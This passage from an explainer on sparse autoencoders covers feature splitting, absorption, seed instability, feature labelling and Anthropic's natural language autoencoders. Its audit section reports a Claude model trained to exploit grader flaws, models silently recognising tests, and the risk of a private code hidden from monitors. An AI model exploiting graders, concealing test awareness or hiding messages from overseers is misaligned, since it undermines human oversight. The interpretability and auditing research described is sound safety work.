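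Anthropic repeated the comparison in 2024 on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models, and reissued the work as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026). Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used them to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. Paulo and colleagues counted only the most active neurons at each token, which raised the neurons' scores, but they remained well below those of SAE features.

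The most recent comparison had a closer result. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested neuron poles against transcoders. Like an SAE, a transcoder has a sparse dictionary, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of copying an activation. An automated test measured how easily a judge could tell which texts belonged to which unit. Neurons and transcoder features scored about the same on the texts that activated each unit most strongly. When the test also included weaker activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the transcoder features' scores.

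Learned features also matched two-word phrases better than neurons did. For each of 1,500 phrases, the researchers picked the feature and the neuron that best predicted it, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The feature was active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none. When they asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several meanings became active. Each of the transcoder's entries combined two to four neurons into a clean feature for the colour.

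A dictionary should therefore make a better gauge than a set of neurons, since a gauge must also be accurate at low readings. But the advantage is clearest for narrow, rare items such as set phrases, which neither the writer nor the official needs a knob for. Shabalin and Piotrowski also used no human raters, so these scores don't show how well people would do with either kind of unit.

They also found that many learned features are close copies of neurons. Across 13 open transcoders, these copies made up a small part of each dictionary but around half of all feature activations in late layers. This helps explain why Arora and colleagues got equally small circuits from neurons and from SAE features. A user who inspects an active feature in those layers will often be looking at a close copy of a neuron without knowing it.

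### Dictionaries anyone can open

Training a dictionary requires access to a model's activations, so outsiders can do it only for models whose weights are public. The largest collection comes from Google DeepMind. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of every Gemma 3 model up to 27 billion parameters, with separate versions for the chat models. The announcement also mentions that the team has given lower priority to basic research on tools like SAEs.

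Alibaba Cloud offers a similar toolkit, Qwen-Scope, for seven models in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. Older collections exist for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

Many of these dictionaries are on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can search features by their explanations and try steering with them. Its *Gemma-3-27B* page, for example, lists a dictionary of about 16,000 entries for the residual stream at layer 16. The writer could search it for "formal" today, but he would be steering Gemma, because none of these collections covers the models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

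### One concept, many entries

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a human concept as a set of data points, such as all formal sentences. A feature also defines a set, made up of all the data points it is active on. In the ideal dictionary, each human concept would have a feature that is active on exactly the same set of data points.

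Several features often divide up what people would treat as one concept, which researchers call feature splitting. One of Bricken's smaller dictionaries had a single feature for Base64 text, while a larger dictionary had three, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary characters.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) explains how the sparsity penalty encourages narrow entries. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries is enough, but a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, needs only one. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each has strength 1, the single entry has strength 1.41 (the diagonal of a unit square), while the strengths of the two separate entries add up to 2. The larger dictionary therefore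 has a lower penalty and copies the model's activity equally well, although it has no entry for blue alone.

To see what larger dictionaries add, the researchers compared eight of them for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 entries. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured how the reconstruction error changed. If the error fell, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the feature duplicated information the smaller dictionary already had. The larger dictionaries had features of both kinds.

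A sparse autoencoder trained on the feature directions in the dictionary of another split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and its features can't be divided further. They doubt that a dictionary of any size will give a canonical set, because small dictionaries are incomplete and large ones contain features that combine simpler ones. They recommend trying several sizes and using the one that suits the task.

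That advice may not be enough for someone looking for a knob. The writer is most likely to find formality as a single entry in a small dictionary. The official may need a large one, because a small dictionary could have no entry about weighing risks, but the large one could split the concept into currency risk, flood risk and hundreds of others. Many of the extra entries in a large dictionary also respond to rare material. Paulo and colleagues ran two dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens of web text. About 30% of the 131,000 entries in the larger dictionary were active at most 200 times, compared with around 10% of the 16,000 in the smaller one.

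Some researchers think splitting reflects how the model works. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) used a different method to break MLP activations into groups of neurons and found a hierarchy, in which the model builds specific concepts by adding neurons to the groups for broader ones. The broader features often covered the causal effects of the narrower ones. On this view, the model has both a general Base64 feature and three specific ones, and dictionaries of different sizes show different levels of the hierarchy.

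*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) instead derives splitting from the training objective alone. It is hard to tell which explanation is right by looking at a dictionary. In the coloured-shapes example, a blue-square entry lowers the penalty whether or not the model ever uses blue squares as a unit. The tests of causal effects are better evidence because they measure what the model does with a feature. They support a hierarchy in the MLP layers, but they don't show that every split an SAE makes is part of it.

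### The missing lion

Splitting at least gives the user features that together cover the concept. In absorption, a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a narrower feature covers them. This is harder to notice because the general feature exists and its label looks right. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) mentions a feature for words that start with the letter L, which may fail to activate on "lion" because the dictionary also has a feature for that word.

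David Chanin and colleagues named the problem in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and proved that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without any loss of accuracy. Suppose "starts with L" and "lion" are perpendicular directions, each with strength 1 in the activation for "lion". An SAE that matched the human concepts would activate both entries, for a total of 2. But if the lion entry points along the sum of the two directions, it can rebuild the activation by itself with a z of 1.41, and the "starts with L" entry stays at zero. The "starts with L" entry still works normally on "lamp", so anyone who checks a few L words will probably conclude that its label is accurate.

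Dorrell's analysis suggests that this is more than an accident of training. He shows that in an optimal dictionary, no feature is active only when another feature is active. But human subcategories work this way. Every lion is an animal, so a lion feature would be active only when the animal feature was. An SAE that reached the best possible score therefore could not contain both features in the form people expect.

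For the official, absorption would be worst in the passages that matter most. Her "risk" gauge could rise on vague talk of dangers but drop to zero in the paragraph about a bank run, because the dictionary has a separate feature for bank runs. Absorption may also partly explain why the slang feature that Kialy and colleagues examined was active almost only on slang but missed three quarters of it, although their study doesn't establish the cause.

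The main remedy for absorption is a Matryoshka SAE. Its training loss covers several nested dictionaries at once, for example the first 1,000 entries alone, then the first 4,000, then all of them. The first 1,000 therefore have to rebuild every activation as well as they can without the rest. Suppose "starts with L" is in that group and "lion" is not. On "lion", the small dictionary has a squared error of 2 if the L entry is inactive and 1 if it is active. Keeping it active raises the penalty on the full dictionary only from 1.41λ to 2λ, so absorption no longer lowers the total loss unless λ is very large.

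Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page says that Matryoshka training helps the SAEs in its new collection detect more useful concepts and resolve flaws. The reasoning is sound, but the training protects a general feature only from narrower features outside its own group. If "risk" and "bank run" are both among the first 1,000 entries, there is still an incentive to leave "risk" inactive when "bank run" is active. A user would have to test a feature on many specific cases, whichever dictionary it came from.

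### A different dictionary from every seed

A setting called the seed determines the random numbers an SAE's weights start from. If dictionaries recovered the model's own features, the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired each feature with its best counterpart in the other dictionary and called it shared if the pair's encoder directions and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions of length 1, so it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

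In Pythia 160M, a small research model, two dictionaries of about 33,000 entries, trained from different random seeds, shared 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 entries shared 30%. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

The overlap depends on how the SAEs are designed and trained. SAEs with ReLU and the older penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller ReLU dictionaries, found that more than 90% of features were shared. Overlap also rose with longer training and fell as dictionaries grew. The 30% figure therefore applies to large TopK dictionaries rather than to SAEs in general, although people usually turn to large dictionaries when a small one lacks the concept they want.

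Some features without a counterpart are still interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. Its best match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and was active on odd characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be treated as a list of the features the model really uses.

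The features in a published dictionary don't change, but the one a writer wants may be missing because of the random seed used in training. If he finds no formality feature, he can't conclude that the model has no such direction, since a dictionary trained with another seed might have included the feature. A saved setting like "feature 4,112 at −2" is useless without the exact dictionary it came from.

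To find out which features survive a change of seed, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, in sizes from 32,000 to a million entries. For most sizes, more than half of the features that appeared with both seeds were copies of neurons. Even the million-entry dictionary had only about 22,000 stable features, close to the layer's 20,480 neuron poles. In the TopK transcoders, many of the other features had barely moved from their random starting directions, but in a JumpReLU transcoder, most of the features in use did move. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model truly represents the features that aren't copies of neurons, including clean ones like "red".

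In an ordinary language model nobody knows the true features, so a dictionary can't be checked against them. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) avoids this problem by using a model whose MLP output is, by construction, a sum of a few known directions. A transcoder matched those directions better than an SAE trained on the MLP outputs did, with an average cosine similarity 52.6% higher. Since the true directions exist in this model, some of the SAE's errors come from the method, at least in this artificial setting.

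*Position* (2025) accepts most of these criticisms but argues for using SAEs to discover concepts nobody had thought of. An incomplete dictionary can still be useful for that purpose, and training with a second seed can reveal more concepts. This is much less helpful to people who already know which concept they want to control.

### Concepts that bend

Every dictionary feature is a straight direction, but models represent some concepts as curved shapes. Days of the week, for example, lie on a circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026) also found curved arrangements for temperature, age, colours and years in Llama 3.1 8B. They call such a shape a manifold, a curve or surface on which nearby points have similar meanings.

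These shapes affect the model's output. When the researchers moved an activation step by step from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples towards the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. The same happened with temperature described in words.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a May 2026 post about the same work, describes three ways straight directions can represent a curve. Shattering uses a separate feature for each spot, such as one for every day of the week. In compact capture, a few features act together as coordinates for the whole shape. A circle lies in a plane, so two coordinates are enough to locate any day on it. Dilution is in between, with a moderate number of partly overlapping features that each cover a stretch of the curve.

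To find out which of these happens in a real model, Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, including ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka versions. They kept only those that accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the activations. For each concept, they counted how many features they needed to rebuild its shape. The reconstruction kept improving well after they had used more features than the number of dimensions the shape occupies. The SAEs were in the diluted state, and on average they did not capture any of the shapes compactly.

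For temperature, one feature with the label "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the curve, and another, "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments", is active at the other. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features for the decade and others for the last digit, which become active once every ten years. All of these features are easy to name, but no single one represents the temperature or the year, so a user has no single knob for setting either as a quantity. The official would have the same problem if the model represents risk as a scale from negligible to catastrophic. She might find separate knobs for "minor inconvenience" and "national disaster", but no setting for a risk of one in fifty.

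The design of the SAE also influences which fragments appear. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that each type of SAE is biased towards concepts that fit its built-in assumptions. On the weekday circle, TopK and ReLU SAEs both produced a feature for each day, but TopK features divided the space by angle and ReLU features divided it with straight boundaries.

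Bhalla and colleagues use the curves to defend SAEs against some of the earlier criticism. A circle can be cut into arcs in many equally good ways, so two seeds may produce different sets of features that both describe the circle correctly. That would explain only part of the disagreement between seeds, because a feature for Supreme Court citations doesn't look like a piece of any curve. Goodfire has an interest in the question because it is developing its own architectures to replace SAEs for this purpose.

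In the meantime, Bhalla and colleagues try to put the fragments back together. Features that cover neighbouring stretches of a curve may point in quite different directions, so comparing directions does not find them. Their method instead groups features that are active together either more often or less often than their overall frequencies would predict. Applied to a TopK-style dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered known shapes for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found one that nobody had been looking for, which tracks degrees of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. They call the method a workaround, because many features respond to more than one concept, which makes the groups less distinct. Still, a scale of scientific uncertainty is closer to what the official wants than any single feature for danger, even though it concerns the accuracy of instruments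 and not the odds that a policy will fail.

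## How does a feature get its name, and how accurate are the names?

Each direction in an SAE's dictionary has a number but no name. Entry 4,112 might activate on stiff apologies or on Bengali text, and a user can't tell which from the dictionary alone. A person could find out by reading the texts that activate the entry, but nobody will do that for 131,000 entries. Researchers therefore use another language model, called the explainer, to name the entries. A writer who searches Neuronpedia for "formal" is searching the names an explainer wrote.

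### From active texts to a label

Paulo and colleagues built an open-source version of the usual procedure for naming features. They recorded where each feature was active in a large sample of web text. For each feature they chose 40 snippets of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens and listed each activation's strength. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote a short label describing what the snippets had in common. One feature was active in "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Its label describes prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often a return or reversal. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

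Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger explainer, scored little better than Llama's, and both did about as well as labels that a person wrote. The choice of snippets matters more. An explainer shown only the strongest activations tends to write a concise, specific label that does not fit the weaker ones. If it is shown snippets from the whole range, the label covers more cases but is sometimes too broad to be informative.

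Snippets of 32 tokens, about two dozen words, are also too short to show patterns that depend on a longer passage. Paulo and colleagues expect features that track such patterns to get poor labels. This is a problem for the official, because a mention of danger fits into two dozen words, but the weight that a briefing gives to risks may show only over several paragraphs.

### Scoring the label

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and others at OpenAI labelled GPT-2 XL's neurons and scored the labels by simulation. GPT-4 read a label and a text, without seeing the real activations, and predicted how active the neuron would be at each token. The score was the correlation between the predictions and the real values. A label scores higher if it identifies the exact tokens that activate the neuron and how strongly each one does. According to Paulo and colleagues, scoring 100,000 features this way can cost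 $18,700 with Llama 3.1 70B and $219,100 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because of this expense, researchers usually tested each label on a few texts that included many of the strongest activations.

Paulo and colleagues proposed cheaper tests, including detection and fuzzing, which cost less than $700 each for the same number of features with Llama. In detection, a scoring model uses the label to predict which snippets in a mix contain text where the feature is active. A label can score well by describing the right kind of text, even if it doesn't identify the right word. In fuzzing, some tokens in each snippet are marked, and the scoring model uses the label to predict whether the feature is active on those tokens. To score well here, a label has to identify the right tokens.

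Suppose a feature is active on "back" only when someone returns to a place. The label "the word 'back'" would do well on fuzzing, because marks on "back" are mostly right and marks on other words are wrong. On detection, it would wrongly match every inactive snippet about back pain. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which replaces free-form labels with a structured language, describes fuzzing as a stricter variant of detection because it tests which words are active. Fuzzing is stricter about position but can be more lenient about context, so it makes sense to use both tests.

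The choice of test snippets can change which label scores highest. For example, a feature might be active on formal prose in general and most active on formal apologies. A test might use ten active snippets, one from each tenth of the activation range, and ten inactive ones. The label "formal apologies" fits the three strongest snippets but only one of the seven weaker ones. "Formal writing" fits nine of the ten active snippets but also two of the inactive ones.

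| Label | Active snippets accepted | Inactive snippets rejected | Score on all 20 | Score with only the three strongest active snippets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| formal apologies | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 14/20 = 0.70 | 13/13 = 1.00 |
| formal writing | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 17/20 = 0.85 | 11/13 = 0.85 |
| writing | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10/20 = 0.50 | 3/13 = 0.23 |

The narrow label gets a perfect score when tested on the strongest activations. The writer would then think he had found a knob for apologies, even though the feature also activates on a tax form. Paulo and colleagues saw the same pattern in real feature dictionaries. Labels made from the strongest examples were better at identifying snippets where the feature was inactive, but their accuracy fell quickly as activations got weaker.

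Even a test across the whole range can give a high score to a label when the feature misses most of what the label describes. The slang feature that Kialy and colleagues examined was active almost only on slang (96.6% of the time) but missed about three quarters of the slang in their sentences. If the same rates held in a detection test, the label "slang" would fit nearly all the active snippets. The inactive snippets, drawn at random from the web, would contain little slang, so the scoring model would correctly reject nearly all of them. The label would score about 0.98, although a user who relied on the feature to detect slang would miss most of it. To reveal this problem, a test needs inactive snippets that match the label. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of inactive examples needs more work.

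Scores from different projects are also hard to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices in the labelling and scoring pipeline account for most of the variance in scores. Its version of simulation, for example, uses one number per text, whereas the 2023 method used one per token. A simulation score of 0.8 therefore means little unless the reader knows how the test worked.

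### Labels from a feature's effects

Like the description of the capital-city neuron, labels based on activating texts describe when a feature activates, but not what changing it will do. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried two ways of labelling features by their effects.

The cheaper one, VocabProj, uses the model's final step, which has a direction for every token in the vocabulary. A token becomes more probable when its direction has a larger dot product with the residual stream. VocabProj applies this step straight to the feature's own direction v:

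w = U · norm(v)

The rows of U are the vocabulary directions, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before its final step. The result, w, has one score per token. An explainer reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a label.

The other method, TokenChange, turns the feature up while the model processes 32 random prompts and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most. Unlike VocabProj, it accounts for what later layers do with the feature.

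The researchers tested each label in both directions. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that should not. The label passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the model continued openings such as "I think" with the feature turned up, and then with each of two random features turned up instead. GPT-4o mini read the label and picked the set of continuations that matched it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. These are the pass rates for SAE features from the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with margins of error of about three percentage points:

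| Source of the label | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest activating texts | 56.4% | 49.6% |
| VocabProj | 20.2% | 48.2% |
| TokenChange | 25.4% | 53.1% |
| One label written from all three kinds of data | 62.7% | 51.6% |
| The three labels joined together | 39.1% | 55.5% |

Labels from activating texts were far better at predicting what activates a feature. On the output test, the differences were small for these features, but output-based labels had a clearer lead for most other kinds. Combining the sources generally worked best.

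Guessing alone would give a pass rate of one third, so the 49.6% pass rate overstates how often the labels help. If the judge guesses whenever a label is no help, and the label helps for a share p of the features, then p + (1 − p)/3 = 0.496, which gives p = 0.24. On that assumption, the usual kind of label gave the judge useful information about the effect of only one feature in four. Some of the failures may come from the test itself, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it fairly noisy, and a feature with a weak effect would fail under any label.

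The two kinds of label can disagree because an SAE's encoder determines what triggers a feature, while its decoder determines what the feature contributes. One of the researchers' example features is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but it promotes the concept of war. Both descriptions are correct, and together they suggest a feature that helps the model write "trade war" or "bidding war". An official who knew only the first label might turn the feature up to get more about market competition and end up with a briefing full of references to war.

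Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the activating-text and VocabProj labels of 100 features by hand. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23 they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23 the VocabProj label was a more general version of the activating-text label. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. The sample included only labels that had passed both tests, so it probably understates how often labels disagree across a whole dictionary.

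A feature can also have a clear effect without a clear trigger. Paulo and colleagues found one that made Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation. It was active wherever such words were likely to come next. That pattern is hard to summarise, and the feature's ordinary label scored only 0.6 on detection. Among the features they studied, those with lower fuzzing scores had slightly better scores for labels that described their effects. A catalogue that hides features with low input scores may therefore hide some useful control knobs.

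Output labels can even help activate some features that seem never to be active. Such features made up up to 29% of the entries in some Gemma 2 dictionaries. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on the output labels and tokens of 1,850 of them. The prompts activated 62% of those from the residual stream but only 9% of those from MLP layers.

These methods can describe only what shows up in particular tokens, so they would struggle with a feature that tracks position in a text, for example. The official could learn from an output label that a "risk" knob mainly promotes words like "catastrophic", but she could not tell from a list of words whether the briefing will weigh the options differently.

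### Do people agree with the scores?

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate 81 labels against a total of 700 snippets, on a four-point scale from "not related to the text" to a full description of the active tokens. They then ranked the labels by human rating and by each automated score, and measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 would mean they were identical.

| Automated score | Rank correlation with human ratings |
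|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal (does the label help a model predict the text?) | 0.34 |
| Embedding (are the label and the text similar in meaning?) | 0.32 |

Fuzzing is therefore a reasonable way to sort thousands of labels into better and worse ones, but it will often misjudge a single label. The human ratings are limited too, because raters judged only whether a label fitted the snippet they saw, not how often the feature fails to activate on its concept elsewhere.

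People find effects harder to judge than triggers. In a study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, six graduate students rated labels for 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, and their ratings broadly confirmed the automated results. The students preferred labels from activating texts for describing triggers, VocabProj labels for describing effects, and combined labels for both. But VocabProj's lead on effects was smaller than in the automated test. The researchers think this is because raters had to notice subtle changes across many texts. In a separate check, the language-model judge was better than three students at matching labels to steered text. A writer trying out a knob on one paragraph would have the same difficulty, with much less text to judge from.

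### Good labels for a model that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested the scores on models with randomized weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026). They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and spread. One version kept the trained lists of numbers that the model looks up for each token, and another used the model's weights from before training. They trained SAEs on all of these and on the normal models, had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing.

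In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new list of random numbers.

The fuzzing score measures whether a label fits a feature, and a label can fit perfectly even if the model does nothing useful with the feature. For example, a model with random weights still looks up the same list of numbers every time the word "retreat" appears. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find a direction that is active on "retreat", and an explainer can label it correctly.

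The trained models did have different features, which the average score failed to pick up. To show this, the researchers measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the feature's total activation on a given token, and the sum runs over all tokens. A feature that is active only on "retreat" has H = 0, while one spread evenly over eight tokens has H = 3. In trained models, H rose from the early layers to the late ones. In random models, it tended to stay low because many features were active on only one or a few tokens. A formality feature needs a high H because formality can appear in almost any wording.

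A high average label score is poor evidence that a dictionary contains useful knobs. Anyone who publishes such a score should also report the score for a random model, so that readers can see how much of it comes from features for single words. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. The gap between trained and random versions was clearer in the smallest Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that label scores separated trained from random one-layer models.

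### New words for a model's concepts

Some features may score badly because the model's concept has no human name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for such concepts. They think familiar names can mislead even when they nearly fit. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a unit that tracked sentiment and called it the sentiment neuron, a name that can lead people to assume the model's idea of sentiment matches their own. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would add a subscript M, for "machine", as a reminder that the two probably differ.

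Chess offers some evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts. Researchers extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and taught them to four top grandmasters.

One objection to coining new words for features is that ordinary language can already describe any concept, given enough words. Hewitt and his co-authors accept that this may be true, but reply that long descriptions are hard to use. People can form "houseboat" and "courthouse" from the word "house", which would be impractical if they had only a paragraph describing a house. But if a paragraph can describe a feature, a control panel could display the paragraph, and the new word would only be a convenience. The argument for new words is stronger for concepts that nobody can describe yet, because a word at least gives people a way to refer to them.

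A later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), shows how to teach a model a new word. The researchers add the word to the vocabulary with its own list of numbers, freeze every other number in the model, and adjust the list until "Give me a ___ answer" produces the answers they want. They trained a word for each of seven simple concepts in Gemma 3 4B, using 2,100 examples per word. On average, the words moved the model 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to the behaviour in the examples. The words for flattery, wrong answers and short answers moved it the full distance, but the word for long answers moved it only 36% of the way.

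New words can also stand for something people have no name for. One word meant "an answer that a stronger Gemini model would consider more probable". It produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers put five examples in the prompt instead. For plain short answers, the examples worked better (92% against 74%).

The researchers then asked Gemma what its new words meant. It said that the word for wrong answers described answers with "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although nobody had given it a definition. To check such descriptions, the researchers put them into the prompt in place of the new words. Long descriptions, which another model compiled from twelve questions, produced 83% of the full effect on average, compared with only 25% for the first one-word synonym Gemma gave.

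Some synonyms worked for no reason a person would guess. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the word that produces single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the word also shortened the answers of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

Training has to start from an existing word, and other synonyms seem to describe that word rather than what the new word learned. The word for short answers started from "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for answers that often use "like" started from "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". This second set had almost no effect in the test. A model's account of its own concept can therefore be misleading.

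Hewitt and colleagues also start with examples of a behaviour, rather than an existing feature, and train a new word to produce that behaviour. To name entry 4,112 this way, someone would first have to collect texts that show what the entry does, which is the hard part of labelling.

### Describing the whole activation in prose

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe activations in text, so they need no dictionary of labeled features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one language model to describe an activation in a few short paragraphs and another to rebuild the activation from that description. An SAE instead represents the activation as a list of active features, which still need names.

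Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes the description. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a list of numbers. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

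An FVE of 1 is a perfect copy, and 0 is no better than guessing the mean.

Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes the features of each that a language model would probably use to predict the next word. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learns to turn them back into activations, which brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. In the second stage, the verbalizer writes new descriptions, and reinforcement learning favors those that the reconstructor can turn into a closer copy of the original activations. The reconstructor improves at the same time through ordinary error correction. The finished systems reach an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

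A description can score well without being true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and some early runs without the first stage did end in garbled text. To check for a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well as before, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. However, the first stage trains the verbalizer on another model's guesses about what is going on inside, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces biases they have not studied carefully.

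### Audits and invented details

The most practical result so far concerns an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Well before the answer began, the descriptions repeatedly referred to the user's first language as Russian. This led the researchers to search for faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

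In a more controlled test, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws, taken from a made-up academic study, in the system that graded its answers. This gave the model odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and an automated auditor had to find their common cause. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new tool and without access to the training data. With other tools, including SAEs, it succeeded in less than 3%. The new tool helped, but most attempts still failed. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights contained a trace of the made-up study.

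Anthropic has also used the descriptions to look for signs that a model recognises it is being tested but doesn't say so. The descriptions contained such signs on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using these figures only for comparisons. In one evaluation, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the descriptions contained fewer signs of suspicion than the model's answers did, probably because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer.

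Descriptions often include details that are not in the text. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" although nothing like it appeared in the text. Another, about a passage on Korean history, correctly identified the subject but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and a claim that appeared at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. Readers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's internal computation that way.

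The official could use this to gauge something that no single feature captures, such as how seriously the model takes a risk. She would have to look for themes that recur over a passage and ignore striking details. It would also take a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes up to about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Running it on every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

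### Steering by editing the description

Since the reconstructor turns text into activations, a person can make a knob by editing a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was going to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. They then ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two results, and added it to the activation at that one token:

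h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

This is ordinary steering in the direction Δ/‖Δ‖. α sets the strength as a fraction of the activation's length. When the strength was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the line usually ended in "mouse" or "house". The researchers put the success rate at roughly half because some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

In the rhyme test, the edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty. Steering with the difference made odd answers more common than steering with a random direction, although the edit never mentioned odd numbers as the answer to give. However,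 the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

The writer could change "formal" to "casual" in a description of his own draft and get a direction without searching a dictionary of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not test this kind of edit, and the results of the edits they did test depended on where they applied them. In Opus 4.6, the rhyme did not change when they replaced the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text instead of adding the difference. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where they could use the layer where earlier research had located the planning of the rhyme.

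## Does turning a named feature do what its name says?

Editing a description is a new way to build a knob. The usual way is to clamp one feature from an SAE's dictionary, which means holding it at a chosen value. The feature's label then serves as a prediction of what clamping will do. If the writer clamps a feature named "formal writing" to a high value, his draft should become more formal and otherwise stay the same.

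### Clamping and the size of the push

An SAE never copies an activation exactly, so a model that ran on the copy ĥ would behave differently even if nobody touched a knob. Researchers therefore keep the error, h − ĥ, and add it back after changing one entry. If the feature has direction d and current value z, and the user sets it to c, the copy changes by (c − z)·d and the error stays the same. The new activation is

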